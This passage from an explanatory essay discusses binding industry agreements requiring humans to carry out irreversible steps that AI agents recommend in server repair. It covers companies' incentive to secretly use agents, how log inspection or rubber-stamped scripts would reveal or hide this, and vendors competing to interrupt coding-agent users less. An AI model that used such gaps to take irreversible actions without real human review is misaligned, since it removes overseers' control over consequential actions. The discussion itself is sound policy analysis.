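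Agreements that bind all competitors would deal with the pressure more directly. If every company that repairs servers had to have people perform the irreversible steps, they would all have the same extra cost. Customers would pay more, but no company would lose business by being careful. Each company would still have a reason to cheat. A company that handles 1,000 of the 20-step jobs a month, and had promised to have people carry out every step, would save $60,000 a month by secretly using agents.

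An inspector with access to the servers' logs would notice some cheating of this kind, because no engineer can perform hundreds of actions an hour. Running scripts without reading them would be much harder to detect, because it technically complies with the agreement. An inspector would need evidence that people had read the advice and sometimes refused it. The parties would also need common terms for what each AI may do and who carries out its recommendations. Hsu and colleagues say that no published standard provides these terms in a form that others can test.

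Without such an agreement, companies that sell coding agents have been competing to interrupt their users less. OpenAI's Codex has an automatic review mode like Anthropic's, and Anthropic advertised its version by publishing a comparison of how well the two resist attacks. Branwen would expect companies to behave this way when nothing binds them, but their behavior gives little indication of what they would do under a rule that applied to all of them.
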